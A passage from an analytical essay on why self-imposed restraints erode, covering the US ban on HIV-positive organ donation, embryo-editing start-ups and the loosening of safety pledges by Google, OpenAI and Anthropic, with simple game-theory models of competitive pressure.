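The same features that protect a good restraint also protect a bad one. In Coate and Morris's theory, a policy can last even when another would leave some people better off and nobody worse off. Freitas-Groff's results suggest that such a policy can also last simply because nobody is paying attention.

American law on organ transplants is an example. In 1988 Congress banned the transplant of organs from donors with HIV, including for research. This was sensible then, because HIV infection was usually fatal. Effective drug combinations arrived in 1996, and many people with HIV then lived long enough to need a new kidney or liver. Organs from donors with HIV might have suited some of them, but American surgeons could not legally test this. In 2008 a South African surgeon, Elmi Muller, began transplanting kidneys between people with HIV, and the patients did well.

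Congress lifted the ban on transplanting organs from donors with HIV in 2013, 25 years after passing it and 17 years after new drugs improved survival for people with the virus. In 2024, Christine Durand and colleagues reported that among 198 kidney recipients with HIV, survival was about the same whether or not the donor had the virus. The ban had stopped American researchers from producing this evidence, and Congress had assigned no one to check whether the ban was still needed.

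The 2013 law allowed the transplants as research and told the health secretary to review the results regularly and decide whether to change the standards. In November 2024 the government stopped requiring these kidney and liver transplants to be part of a study.

A scheduled review is a common remedy, but its effect depends on who carries it out and what they are allowed to consider. When Australia banned human cloning in 2002, Parliament required an independent review within a few years. The reviewers recommended keeping the ban on cloned babies but allowing scientists to make cloned embryos for research. Parliament agreed in 2006, by 34 votes to 32 in the Senate. The shift came mostly from legislators reconsidering how to weigh possible treatments against the status of an embryo. This was erosion by the definition used here, and the scheduled review determined its timing.

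A review can also leave a rule unchanged. After CRISPR arrived, the Council of Europe's bioethics committee re-examined Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention. In 2021 it concluded that the conditions for changing the article were not met, and it only clarified some of the terms.

An expiry date goes further than a review, because the restraint ends if nobody acts. This works when researchers can soon measure the danger, but it suits mirror life badly, since a single lapse could let someone make a bacterium that nobody could recall. For such a danger, legislators could make the ban permanent and say in advance what evidence would justify lifting it. They would still have to name someone to look at the evidence, which Congress neglected to do in 1988.

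## How competition weakens restraint

Scientists may wish that nobody would do an experiment and still do it because they expect a rival to. Structural biologists who are racing rivals work faster and less carefully than colleagues who aren't. Several companies have announced plans to edit embryos since 2025, and some people already call edited babies inevitable, although no company appears to have started a pregnancy.

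### Two games

Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to hold back from a risky experiment, without knowing what the other will do. The table uses invented numbers to show what each outcome is worth to one laboratory. The other laboratory has the same payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Proceed** | 4 | 2 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, a laboratory gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by holding back. If the rival proceeds, the laboratory gets 2 by proceeding and nothing by holding back. Proceeding is better in either case, so both laboratories proceed and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Promises don't help, because a laboratory that trusts its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

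Now swap the two highest payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Proceed** | 3 | 2 |

In an assurance game between two laboratories, each would rather hold back if the other does, perhaps because its scientists think the experiment is too dangerous to be worth the credit. But if one proceeds, the danger exists anyway, and the laboratory that held back also loses the credit.

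Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then pays 4*p* on average. Proceeding pays 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, which averages 2 + *p*. Holding back is worthwhile if

4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so *p* ≥ 2/3.

An even chance that its rival will hold back is not enough to justify a laboratory holding back too. If it holds back and the rival proceeds, its payoff is 2 lower than if it had also proceeded, whereas proceeding while the rival holds back lowers its payoff by only 1.

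Having more rivals makes restraint much harder. Suppose a laboratory has four rivals, and any one of them can undermine restraint by proceeding. If they decide independently and each holds back with probability *q*, the chance that all four do is *q*⁴, which reaches 2/3 only when *q* is about 90%. A laboratory that thought each rival 80% likely to hold back would see only a 41% chance that all four would. That is below 2/3, so it would proceed.

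Real rivals seldom decide independently. If all four will hold back as long as a particular law stays in force, a laboratory only has to judge whether the law will last, and a two-thirds chance that it will is again enough for the laboratory to hold back too.

A penalty for proceeding can change the game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty worth 1.5 cuts the payoffs from proceeding to 2.5 and 0.5. Holding back is then better only if the rival also holds back, so the laboratories are in an assurance game. A penalty worth more than 2 makes holding back better whatever the rival does. Bad publicity may have been such a penalty for the early biotechnology companies that voluntarily followed the NIH's rules.

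Outsiders can't easily tell which game people are in. Scientists complied with the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA work, and the two leading rivals in flu research joined the 2012 pause, so some scientists will evidently hold back if their competitors do. But a short pause requires little sacrifice, and people who accept one might not accept a permanent ban. Both tables also leave out conscience. A scientist who thinks an experiment is wrong may prefer to hold back even if no one else does.

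### Rushing in structural biology

Researchers often choose how much to check before proceeding, rather than whether to proceed. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how competition affects this choice among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

Hill and Stein took their data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental evidence. One of the scores is resolution, the fineness of detail in the X-ray data, which scientists can improve by spending longer on their crystals. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, including only the first one released for each protein. They estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it.

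They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to involve a race, meaning that a second team had already deposited its own version when the first team's appeared. Scientists finished these projects more than two months faster, and the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

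Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why work on important proteins is lower in quality. Hill and Stein found that adjusting for the size of the molecule made little difference. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which receive federal money to deposit a wide variety of structures and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in journals, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty were the only cause, these groups' structures of important proteins should have shown the same drop in quality, but the drop was smaller. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers also worked faster and made fewer quality checks when they believed a project was very competitive.

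The rewards for winning were modest. In an earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that winners received more attention, but that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Competition for these rewards was apparently still enough to make scientists less careful.

These scientists weren't breaking any norm, so the results cannot show that competition makes people defy a taboo. They are more relevant to conditional restraints, such as the rule that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until editing is reliable, because somebody has to decide when the checks are good enough. In structural biology, later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at an estimated cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, but a doctor could not redo a bad embryo edit after the child was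 born.

### The embryo-editing companies

Between June 2025 and March 2026, the press reported on four American companies that hoped to edit embryos or were studying whether they could do so safely. Editing tools had improved, and some observers expected the Trump administration to relax the rules because it liked deregulation and supported fertility treatment (NPR, 2025).

| Company | Stated aim | Interest abroad | What happened |
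|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio, California | Prevent disease; make genetic technology as common as glasses | Considered trials on adults in Honduras | Ran out of money and stopped work in late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics, New York | End genetic disease | Had a related company in the Cayman Islands | Closed after about four months, when its founders fell out |
| Preventive, California | Find out whether editing can safely correct devastating conditions | Reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates | Emerged in October 2025 with $30 million |
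| Origin Genomics, New York | Correct severe, well-understood diseases | Says it will work only in the United States | Launched in March 2026; still testing its technology on cells in September |

Preventive had by far the largest announced funding. Its backers included Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*. Bootstrap's chief executive, Chase Denecke, told WIRED that the company had promising laboratory results but couldn't interest enough investors.

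Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur who had left college to start a genetic screening firm, co-founded Manhattan Genomics and then started Origin Genomics. Her co-founder at Manhattan Genomics, Eriona Hysolli, said they parted because Tie separately controlled a Cayman company of the same name. Tie said Hysolli had known about it from the start. Tie returned the investors' money.

The companies' most sympathetic customers are couples who would pass a serious disease to every embryo, but such couples are rare. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year are to such couples. India might have 200 couples certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and sub-Saharan Africa perhaps thousands certain to pass on the mutations behind sickle-cell disease. Yet Manhattan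 Genomics hoped to build a trillion-dollar business, according to Cross's *Embryo editing entrepreneur Cathy Tie closes one startup and begins another* (2026). A company with that ambition would have a strong reason to move from rare diseases to common ones, or to enhancement.

Some supporters want enhancement from the start. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, argued on a slide that germline modification was only for enhancement, because screening already deals with nearly all serious genetic disease. Bootstrap asked on its website why only the tall should have "tall genes". Tie says Origin will work only on disease. But when a *Guardian* reporter asked whether she would always oppose enhancement, she said that her gut reaction was against it and that "society is complex", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Why gene-editing babies is moral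 and certain to happen*.

Tie's best argument is about openness. She told NPR that her company wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions", which would at least be an improvement on He Jiankui's secret experiment. She also argues that delay harms people and that global consensus will never come.

Critics think the companies are rushing to solve a problem that has a safer solution. Fyodor Urnov, the Berkeley gene-editing researcher, told Zimmer that doctors had used ordinary IVF safely about 15 million times since 1978, and that nobody could ever fully remove the risks of editing. Stanford law professor Hank Greely said in NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025) that if Silicon Valley moves fast and breaks things in reproduction, "the things you are breaking are babies". Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready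 to bet on embryo editing*, oppose any use for at least ten years.

Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, told Undark that some people in the field were naive about what could go wrong. She wants editing to start with the rare couples who have no alternative, but would consider it for others if it proved safe.

Competition could also begin among parents. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects many users to be people who "may do it reluctantly". If enough parents paid for a taller child, others might feel they had to do the same, and few of the children would then stand out. Those parents would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and a ban might leave most of them better off.

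### Going abroad

A national law gives companies a reason to look for another country to work in. Denecke said Bootstrap was considering Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical studies, for gene editing in adults rather than embryos. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The three cell and gene therapy organisations that proposed a ten-year moratorium thought it would take much more than a decade just to understand the risks.

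A permissive country could earn fees from the clinics while other countries dealt with many of the consequences, since patients would return home to raise their children. But The Guardian (2026) reported in July that no country allowed human germline editing, so a company would probably have to rely on a gap in some country's law and persuade doctors and patients to take part.

A company would also need the gene-editing tools. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base editing and a newer technique called prime editing, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. That condition could bind a company that signed a licence wherever it works, but one that never signed could still look for a country where the institute holds no patent.

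Tie hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws to work without leaving the United States. These laws let some patients try treatments that the FDA has not approved. *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports her plan in Biopolitical Times, the blog of the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing. The federal Right to Try law covers only drugs that have been through an initial safety trial, which no edited embryo has. Some states go further, but a state can't exempt a company from federal drug law, so her plan looks doubtful.

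### A weaker taboo and an untested law

People now openly propose editing babies, which shows that the taboo against it has weakened. Founders announced their plans in press releases and recruited respected scientists as advisers. In April 2026 the Hastings Center, a leading bioethics institute, invited Tie to debate the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, who agreed that editing should be allowed for some diseases when no other option exists. Biopolitical Times' *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* criticised the event for giving the false impression that opponents agreed, since both speakers had argued in favour of editing.

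The companies did not start this change. Dickenson et al. (2020) had already written with regret that the consensus against heritable changes had collapsed. But many scientists who privately favour embryo editing still won't say so in public, so the taboo has not disappeared.

No American company appears to have broken the law. Hurlbut says the budget clause that stops the FDA from considering germline trials has "held a line" while people discuss what should replace it. But the two closures are poor evidence that the law works, because start-ups in legal businesses also run out of money and lose founders. The ban may have put off Bootstrap's investors, but Preventive raised $30 million under the same ban.

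None of the four companies is known to have a method ready for patients, so the law has not yet had to stop one. The law will face a harder test when a company has spent its investors' money on a technique it believes is safe but can't sell at home.

There is also little sign that these companies have loosened their standards because of one another. Better tools, rich investors and hopes of deregulation are enough to explain why they appeared at about the same time. Rivalry may matter more because of what people infer from it. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who used to edit embryos at Oregon Health & Science University, told Undark that the sudden arrival of several start-ups was no coincidence, and that perhaps "some people know more than scientists know in academic labs". If investors reason this way, each new company will encourage others to hurry, regardless of what it has achieved.

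The ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos leaves much of the field to private money. Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo screening, will support the next stage of the Columbia base-editing research. The company told Zimmer that it saw itself as a "natural pathway" for bringing such technologies into clinics. A public funder could pay for the same experiments without having a product to sell.

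### "Others will do it anyway"

He Jiankui saw his experiment as a necessary step towards an inevitable future, according to *Heritable consequences*, an essay from the National Association of Science Writers. Soon after the births, MIT Technology Review predicted that if China stopped such work, "it will just happen somewhere else". Kleeman's (2026) profile of Tie was headlined *‘There is no way to stop this’*. AI companies often make a similar claim about their competitors.

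A useful forecast specifies who will act and roughly when, so that it can be proved wrong. The 2018 prediction had no date. After eight years it has apparently still not come true, though He Jiankui's punishment may have deterred the people who would otherwise have acted.

Mitochondrial replacement better supports the view that bans only move work elsewhere. The procedure is still prohibited in the United States, but STAT found in a 2026 investigation that clinics in countries with little regulation now offer it routinely. The ban may still have reduced the number of treatments or delayed them, but we can't tell by how much without knowing how many American patients would have been treated at home.

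An accurate forecast doesn't justify going ahead unless the company can also show that holding back would make little difference, because a rival would do the same thing at about the same time. This might be true of mirror bacteria, where a single escape could cause a disaster. It is much less plausible for embryo editing, because each company would edit different children. If one company goes ahead in Honduras, another that holds back in New York still protects its own patients' children from the risk.

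A company could reply that it would be more careful than whoever acts in its place. This is a better argument, and Tie's promise of openness comes close to it. But the company would have to stay careful during a race, and evidence from structural biology suggests that many scientists don't.

One way to tell whether a claim about rivals is a forecast or an excuse is to ask what the speaker would do if the rivals credibly stopped. A speaker who only fears being left behind should be willing to stop too, and should welcome inspections and penalties that bind everyone. If the speaker would carry on regardless, the rivals are an excuse. Manhattan Genomics mainly argued that editing could end genetic disease, an argument that does not depend on what anyone else does. It campaigned to revise the American restrictions, which would be odd if it mainly feared its competitors, because the change would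 have freed them as well.

A company's internal records would be better evidence of whether competition weakened its restraint than its public statements. If the company had already planned to start trials in 2028 when it first heard of a rival, the rival didn't cause the plan. Competition probably did matter if the company cut its safety tests the month after a competitor announced a breakthrough.

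The claim can also be self-fulfilling. In the assurance game, a laboratory that thinks its rival is 70% likely to hold back should also hold back, because the expected payoff is 2.8, compared with 2.7 for proceeding. If news coverage lowers its estimate to 60%, holding back has an expected payoff of 2.4 and proceeding 2.6. Restraint then fails even though neither the danger nor the reward has changed. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* raised a related concern that coverage of the Columbia study could make embryo editing seem "more inevitable than the evidence supports".

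Opponents of embryo editing have the opposite incentive. Laboratories find it easier to hold back if they believe their rivals will too, so opponents have a reason to insist that nothing is inevitable even when they privately doubt it. Clinics' hiring, laboratory results and applications to ethics committees are better evidence of what rivals are about to do than either side's confidence.

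## What became of AI companies' voluntary restraints

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each weakened a prominent promise to limit their own work on AI, and all three cited competition. Senior people who had made the promises were still in charge at the time. Some other restraints have held, including one that Anthropic kept even though the US government penalised the company for it.

### Google's pledge on weapons

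In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it. In June 2018 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded with a set of AI principles he had worked out with Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and other senior staff, according to 9to5Google's *Google's AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability*.

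Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy: weapons and other technology whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technology likely to cause overall harm, and technology that violated international law and human rights.

Google's pledge to limit its work on artificial intelligence still allowed much military work, including cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reasonably called it vague. For example, software that finds people in drone footage can help to kill them, but its makers could say its main purpose is to sort video.

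On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole list of four refusals. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) reported in the Washington Post article *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the list had still been online on 30 January. The new principles promised "appropriate human oversight". They kept the last refusal only as a general aim to respect international law and human rights, and dropped the other three.

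Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced the change to its AI principles in *Responsible AI*, where they described the update as routine. They also cited a "global competition" for leadership in AI, according to Fortune (2025), and a second Fortune report (2025) quoted their view that "democracies should lead in AI development". That view is a reason to help elected governments defend themselves, but a poor reason to drop a promise against surveillance that breaks international norms, since a democracy could lead in AI and still keep that promise.

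EPIC, an American privacy group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had replaced its old commitments with vague language that could allow work on weapons. Google's rivals had already started dropping similar commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also abandoned bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

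Hassabis was an odd person to announce the change. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he said the two companies had agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. In 2018 he signed a public pledge against helping to develop lethal autonomous weapons.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Staff were to rate each new model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would keep developing it only if the risk was high or lower. An early commentary, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, credited both OpenAI and Anthropic with "real and costly commitments", but did not consider either company's document adequate yet.

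In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, admit the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

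The third condition contains the main argument for the clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than they used to, while annoying its customers. But the least careful company then influences everyone else's standards. Suppose we could score safeguards out of ten, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 4. OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the rival. If another company then released a system at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4. Each step might add little risk, and OpenAI itself would judge how much.

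Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to drop mass persuasion from the risks the framework had to cover. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning. A more technical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. The company also had not decided what to do about models in the most dangerous category.

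The rewrite also added some things, including reports on how OpenAI designs its safeguards and checks that they work. The clause is only a permission. OpenAI would have to acknowledge using it, and does not appear to have done so. In a later document about its legal obligations, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

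Anthropic's promise was the most demanding of the three. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. More capable models would need stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them outpaced its safeguards.

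The company planned to test a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next without reaching that level. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, the company would stop training.

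In the same document, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did "not mean it is acceptable for" its own to be dangerous. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state on the way to causing a global catastrophe, and even then it would consult governments first. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government that year, the company said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

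Anthropic then revised the policy several times.

| Date | Main loosening | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Regular tests every six months instead of three; no fixed sixfold margin | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones; nobody could yet calculate the right margin |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
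| May 2025 | Security for the third safety level need not stop sophisticated insiders | Insider theft adds little to the risks concerned |
| February 2026 | No unilateral commitment to pause | One company's pause might make the world less safe |
| July 2026 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular staff | Some contents are very sensitive, and the company is growing |

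The early changes were partly revision, since Anthropic argued that particular rules did little for safety. The timing of the May 2025 change is less reassuring, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before it first put the third level's safeguards into force and had to meet that standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

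In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry remained ambitious, but the company wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

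Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an accompanying post. The company had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it could not tell whether its models had crossed one. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. The American government had also become more interested in competitiveness than safety. Some of the later safeguards, such as security against the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

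Defenders of the change also argue that the old rule put pressure on risk assessors to conclude that a model was safe, because finding it very dangerous could have forced Anthropic to stop work, perhaps for years. A company that can report bad news without shutting itself down may report it more honestly. The new policy requires a published risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. But honest reports are less useful if nobody has to act on the dangers they describe.

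Anthropic retained some commitments to delay. It has promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show their own models are safe and it cannot yet do the same. These promises suit the assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. They don't cover the situation Anthropic said it expected, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Since April 2026 the company has also said that it may pause in other circumstances. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing".

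The February change was erosion by the definition used here. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would not reduce the danger, which may be correct, but it did not argue that the danger was smaller than it had thought in 2023. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic knew in 2023 that competitors might do this but made the commitment anyway, and its customers, employees and critics were entitled to take it seriously.

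### Were the founders still there?

| Promise | Earlier position | Later position | Original advocates when it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | No weapons made "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | List deleted; "appropriate human oversight" (2025) | Pichai still chief executive; Hassabis, an early supporter of military limits, announced the change |
| OpenAI, 2023 | No release above medium risk after safeguards | "We may adjust our requirements" if a rival lacks safeguards (2025) | Sam Altman still chief executive; the first head of the preparedness team had moved to other work |
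| Anthropic, 2023 | "Pause the scaling" if safeguards fall behind | "Cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (2026) | Dario Amodei still chief executive; an originator of such policies led the rewriting |

Anthropic is the clearest evidence against the idea that restraints weaken because their founders leave. Its policy followed a model that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a testing organisation now called METR, were developing in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on that idea, later joined Anthropic and pushed for about a year to remove the commitment to stop unilaterally. He had never expected these policies to make one company stop while others carried on, and he saw the change as correcting a misunderstanding of the original plan.

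OpenAI fits the hypothesis somewhat better. In July 2024, nine months before it rewrote its preparedness framework, OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Madry, who had led the team that wrote the first version. But the new clause was about rivals, and Altman had run the company throughout, except for a few days in November 2023.

Whether the founders of Google's pledge left depends on who counts as a founder. The executives who wrote it stayed, but there was more turnover among the employees who had forced them to write it. Meredith Whittaker, one of the leading organisers, left in 2019. In 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, without success. Google's leaders may never have been very attached to the pledge, and by 2025 they had less reason to fear their staff.

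A person's job can also change while they hold it. Amodei ran a company of fewer than 200 people when Anthropic adopted its policy. By the time he approved the 2026 version, the company had thousands of employees and very large commitments to investors and suppliers. That growth might explain why he changed his mind, but turnover cannot, because he never left.

### Growth and dilution

These companies grew so fast that newcomers could have far outnumbered the original staff even if nobody had resigned. The table compares approximate headcounts around the time of each promise and when it changed. The last column uses the dilution model, assuming that recruits acquire 80% of the commitment of the people they join.

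| Company | Staff near the promise | Staff near the change | Largest possible share of original staff | Commitment left in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (parent company) | 89,000 (mid-2018) | 183,000 (end of 2024) | 49% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 770 (late 2023) | 3,000 (mid-2025) | 26% | 81% |
| Anthropic | 160 (mid-2023) | 2,500 (early 2026) | 6% | 66% |

The Google figures are reliable because they come from its parent company's financial reports, but the others are rougher. Anthropic's 2,500 is from Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which took it from Wikipedia, and the earlier figure is from press reports. An error of a few hundred would not change the overall pattern. Anthropic's staff doubled about four times in under three years, so at least 15 out of 16 employees had arrived after the policy's first summer.

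Google still had the most original staff of the three companies, yet it deleted its pledge completely. If dilution of the original staff had caused the loosening, Google should have changed least. The number of original staff remaining does not predict what happened to the promises, though three companies with very different promises cannot settle the matter.

There is also direct evidence that Anthropic's newcomers still care about the danger. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including 533 at Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter supporting tools to slow AI development deliberately. Anthropic had less than a third that many employees in mid-2023, so most of its signatories must have joined later. But they were asking governments to act, which is easier than asking one's own employer to stop alone.

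Growth directly weakened one safeguard at Anthropic. The company had promised to show its full risk reports to all regular staff, so that anyone could object if the public version was misleading. It now promises to show them to at least 200 people, citing its growth as a reason. Secrets are harder to keep among thousands of people, but the change means most employees must trust a minority to notice problems.

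### The people who left

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much cleverer than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported soon afterwards that the team had never received the promised computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

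If that report is right, the promise failed while its advocates were still at the company, and they left partly because of that failure. Someone who knew only the dates might think their departure caused the neglect. Departures can still make things worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

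The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic two weeks before the company dropped its commitment to pause. He said the safety team "constantly [faces] pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Sharma's concerns went well beyond AI, and the timing alone does not show that he was objecting to the new policy.

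When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, he wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (PBS, 2026). His account supports the explanation that competition weakened the companies' voluntary restraints.

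David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). People who resign in protest are an unrepresentative sample, since satisfied colleagues rarely make public statements, but Robinson's job had given him an unusually good view of how OpenAI assessed its models.

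On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Skilled researchers are scarce, so many departures would hurt a company, and people who have left can speak more freely. But the staff who remained would be those least inclined to object. Anthropic's policy relies on employees to read the full risk reports and complain if something is wrong. If the 200 most worried readers took Bengio's advice, Anthropic could replace them with 200 less worried ones and still meet the exact terms of its policy.

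Whether to leave depends on how much influence a worried employee has. Leike led a team and had a public promise of resources, but apparently could not get them. But pressure from employees won the 2018 pledge at Google because thousands of people objected to one contract at the same time, most of them while keeping their jobs.

### How far companies kept their wider promises

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and checked each company's public disclosures against it.

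OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average across the 16 companies was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. The scores cover only visible behaviour, so a company with excellent security that kept quiet about it would get no credit, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. A zero therefore means that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its word, not that it had broken it.

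At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more specific commitments, and a few others joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by a summit in Paris the following February, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

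Several signatories published their safety frameworks late or not at all. Elon Musk's company xAI released a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and took about six. By the end of that year, twelve companies had published frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can be deadly (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had specified what would make them stop developing a model, although this was a central part of what they had promised.

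SaferAI's standard was higher than the text the companies had signed, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company kept about a third of its promise. The study is better evidence of the frameworks' quality than of the companies' good faith. Anthropic's 2026 policy is harder to excuse, because a company that will not commit to pausing alone will struggle to explain how it still meets a commitment not to develop a model whose risks it cannot control.

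Even a simple promise can lead to an argument about whether a company has kept it. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments. It had called the March version "experimental", and although millions of people could use the model by then, the text of the commitments did not make clear whether such a release counted.

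The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, asks independent experts to grade companies on their safety practices. In July 2026 it gave failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, which came last. xAI and Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The two companies faced much the same competitive pressure, so competition evidently leaves managers some choice about safety.

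### "Not a safe AI company"

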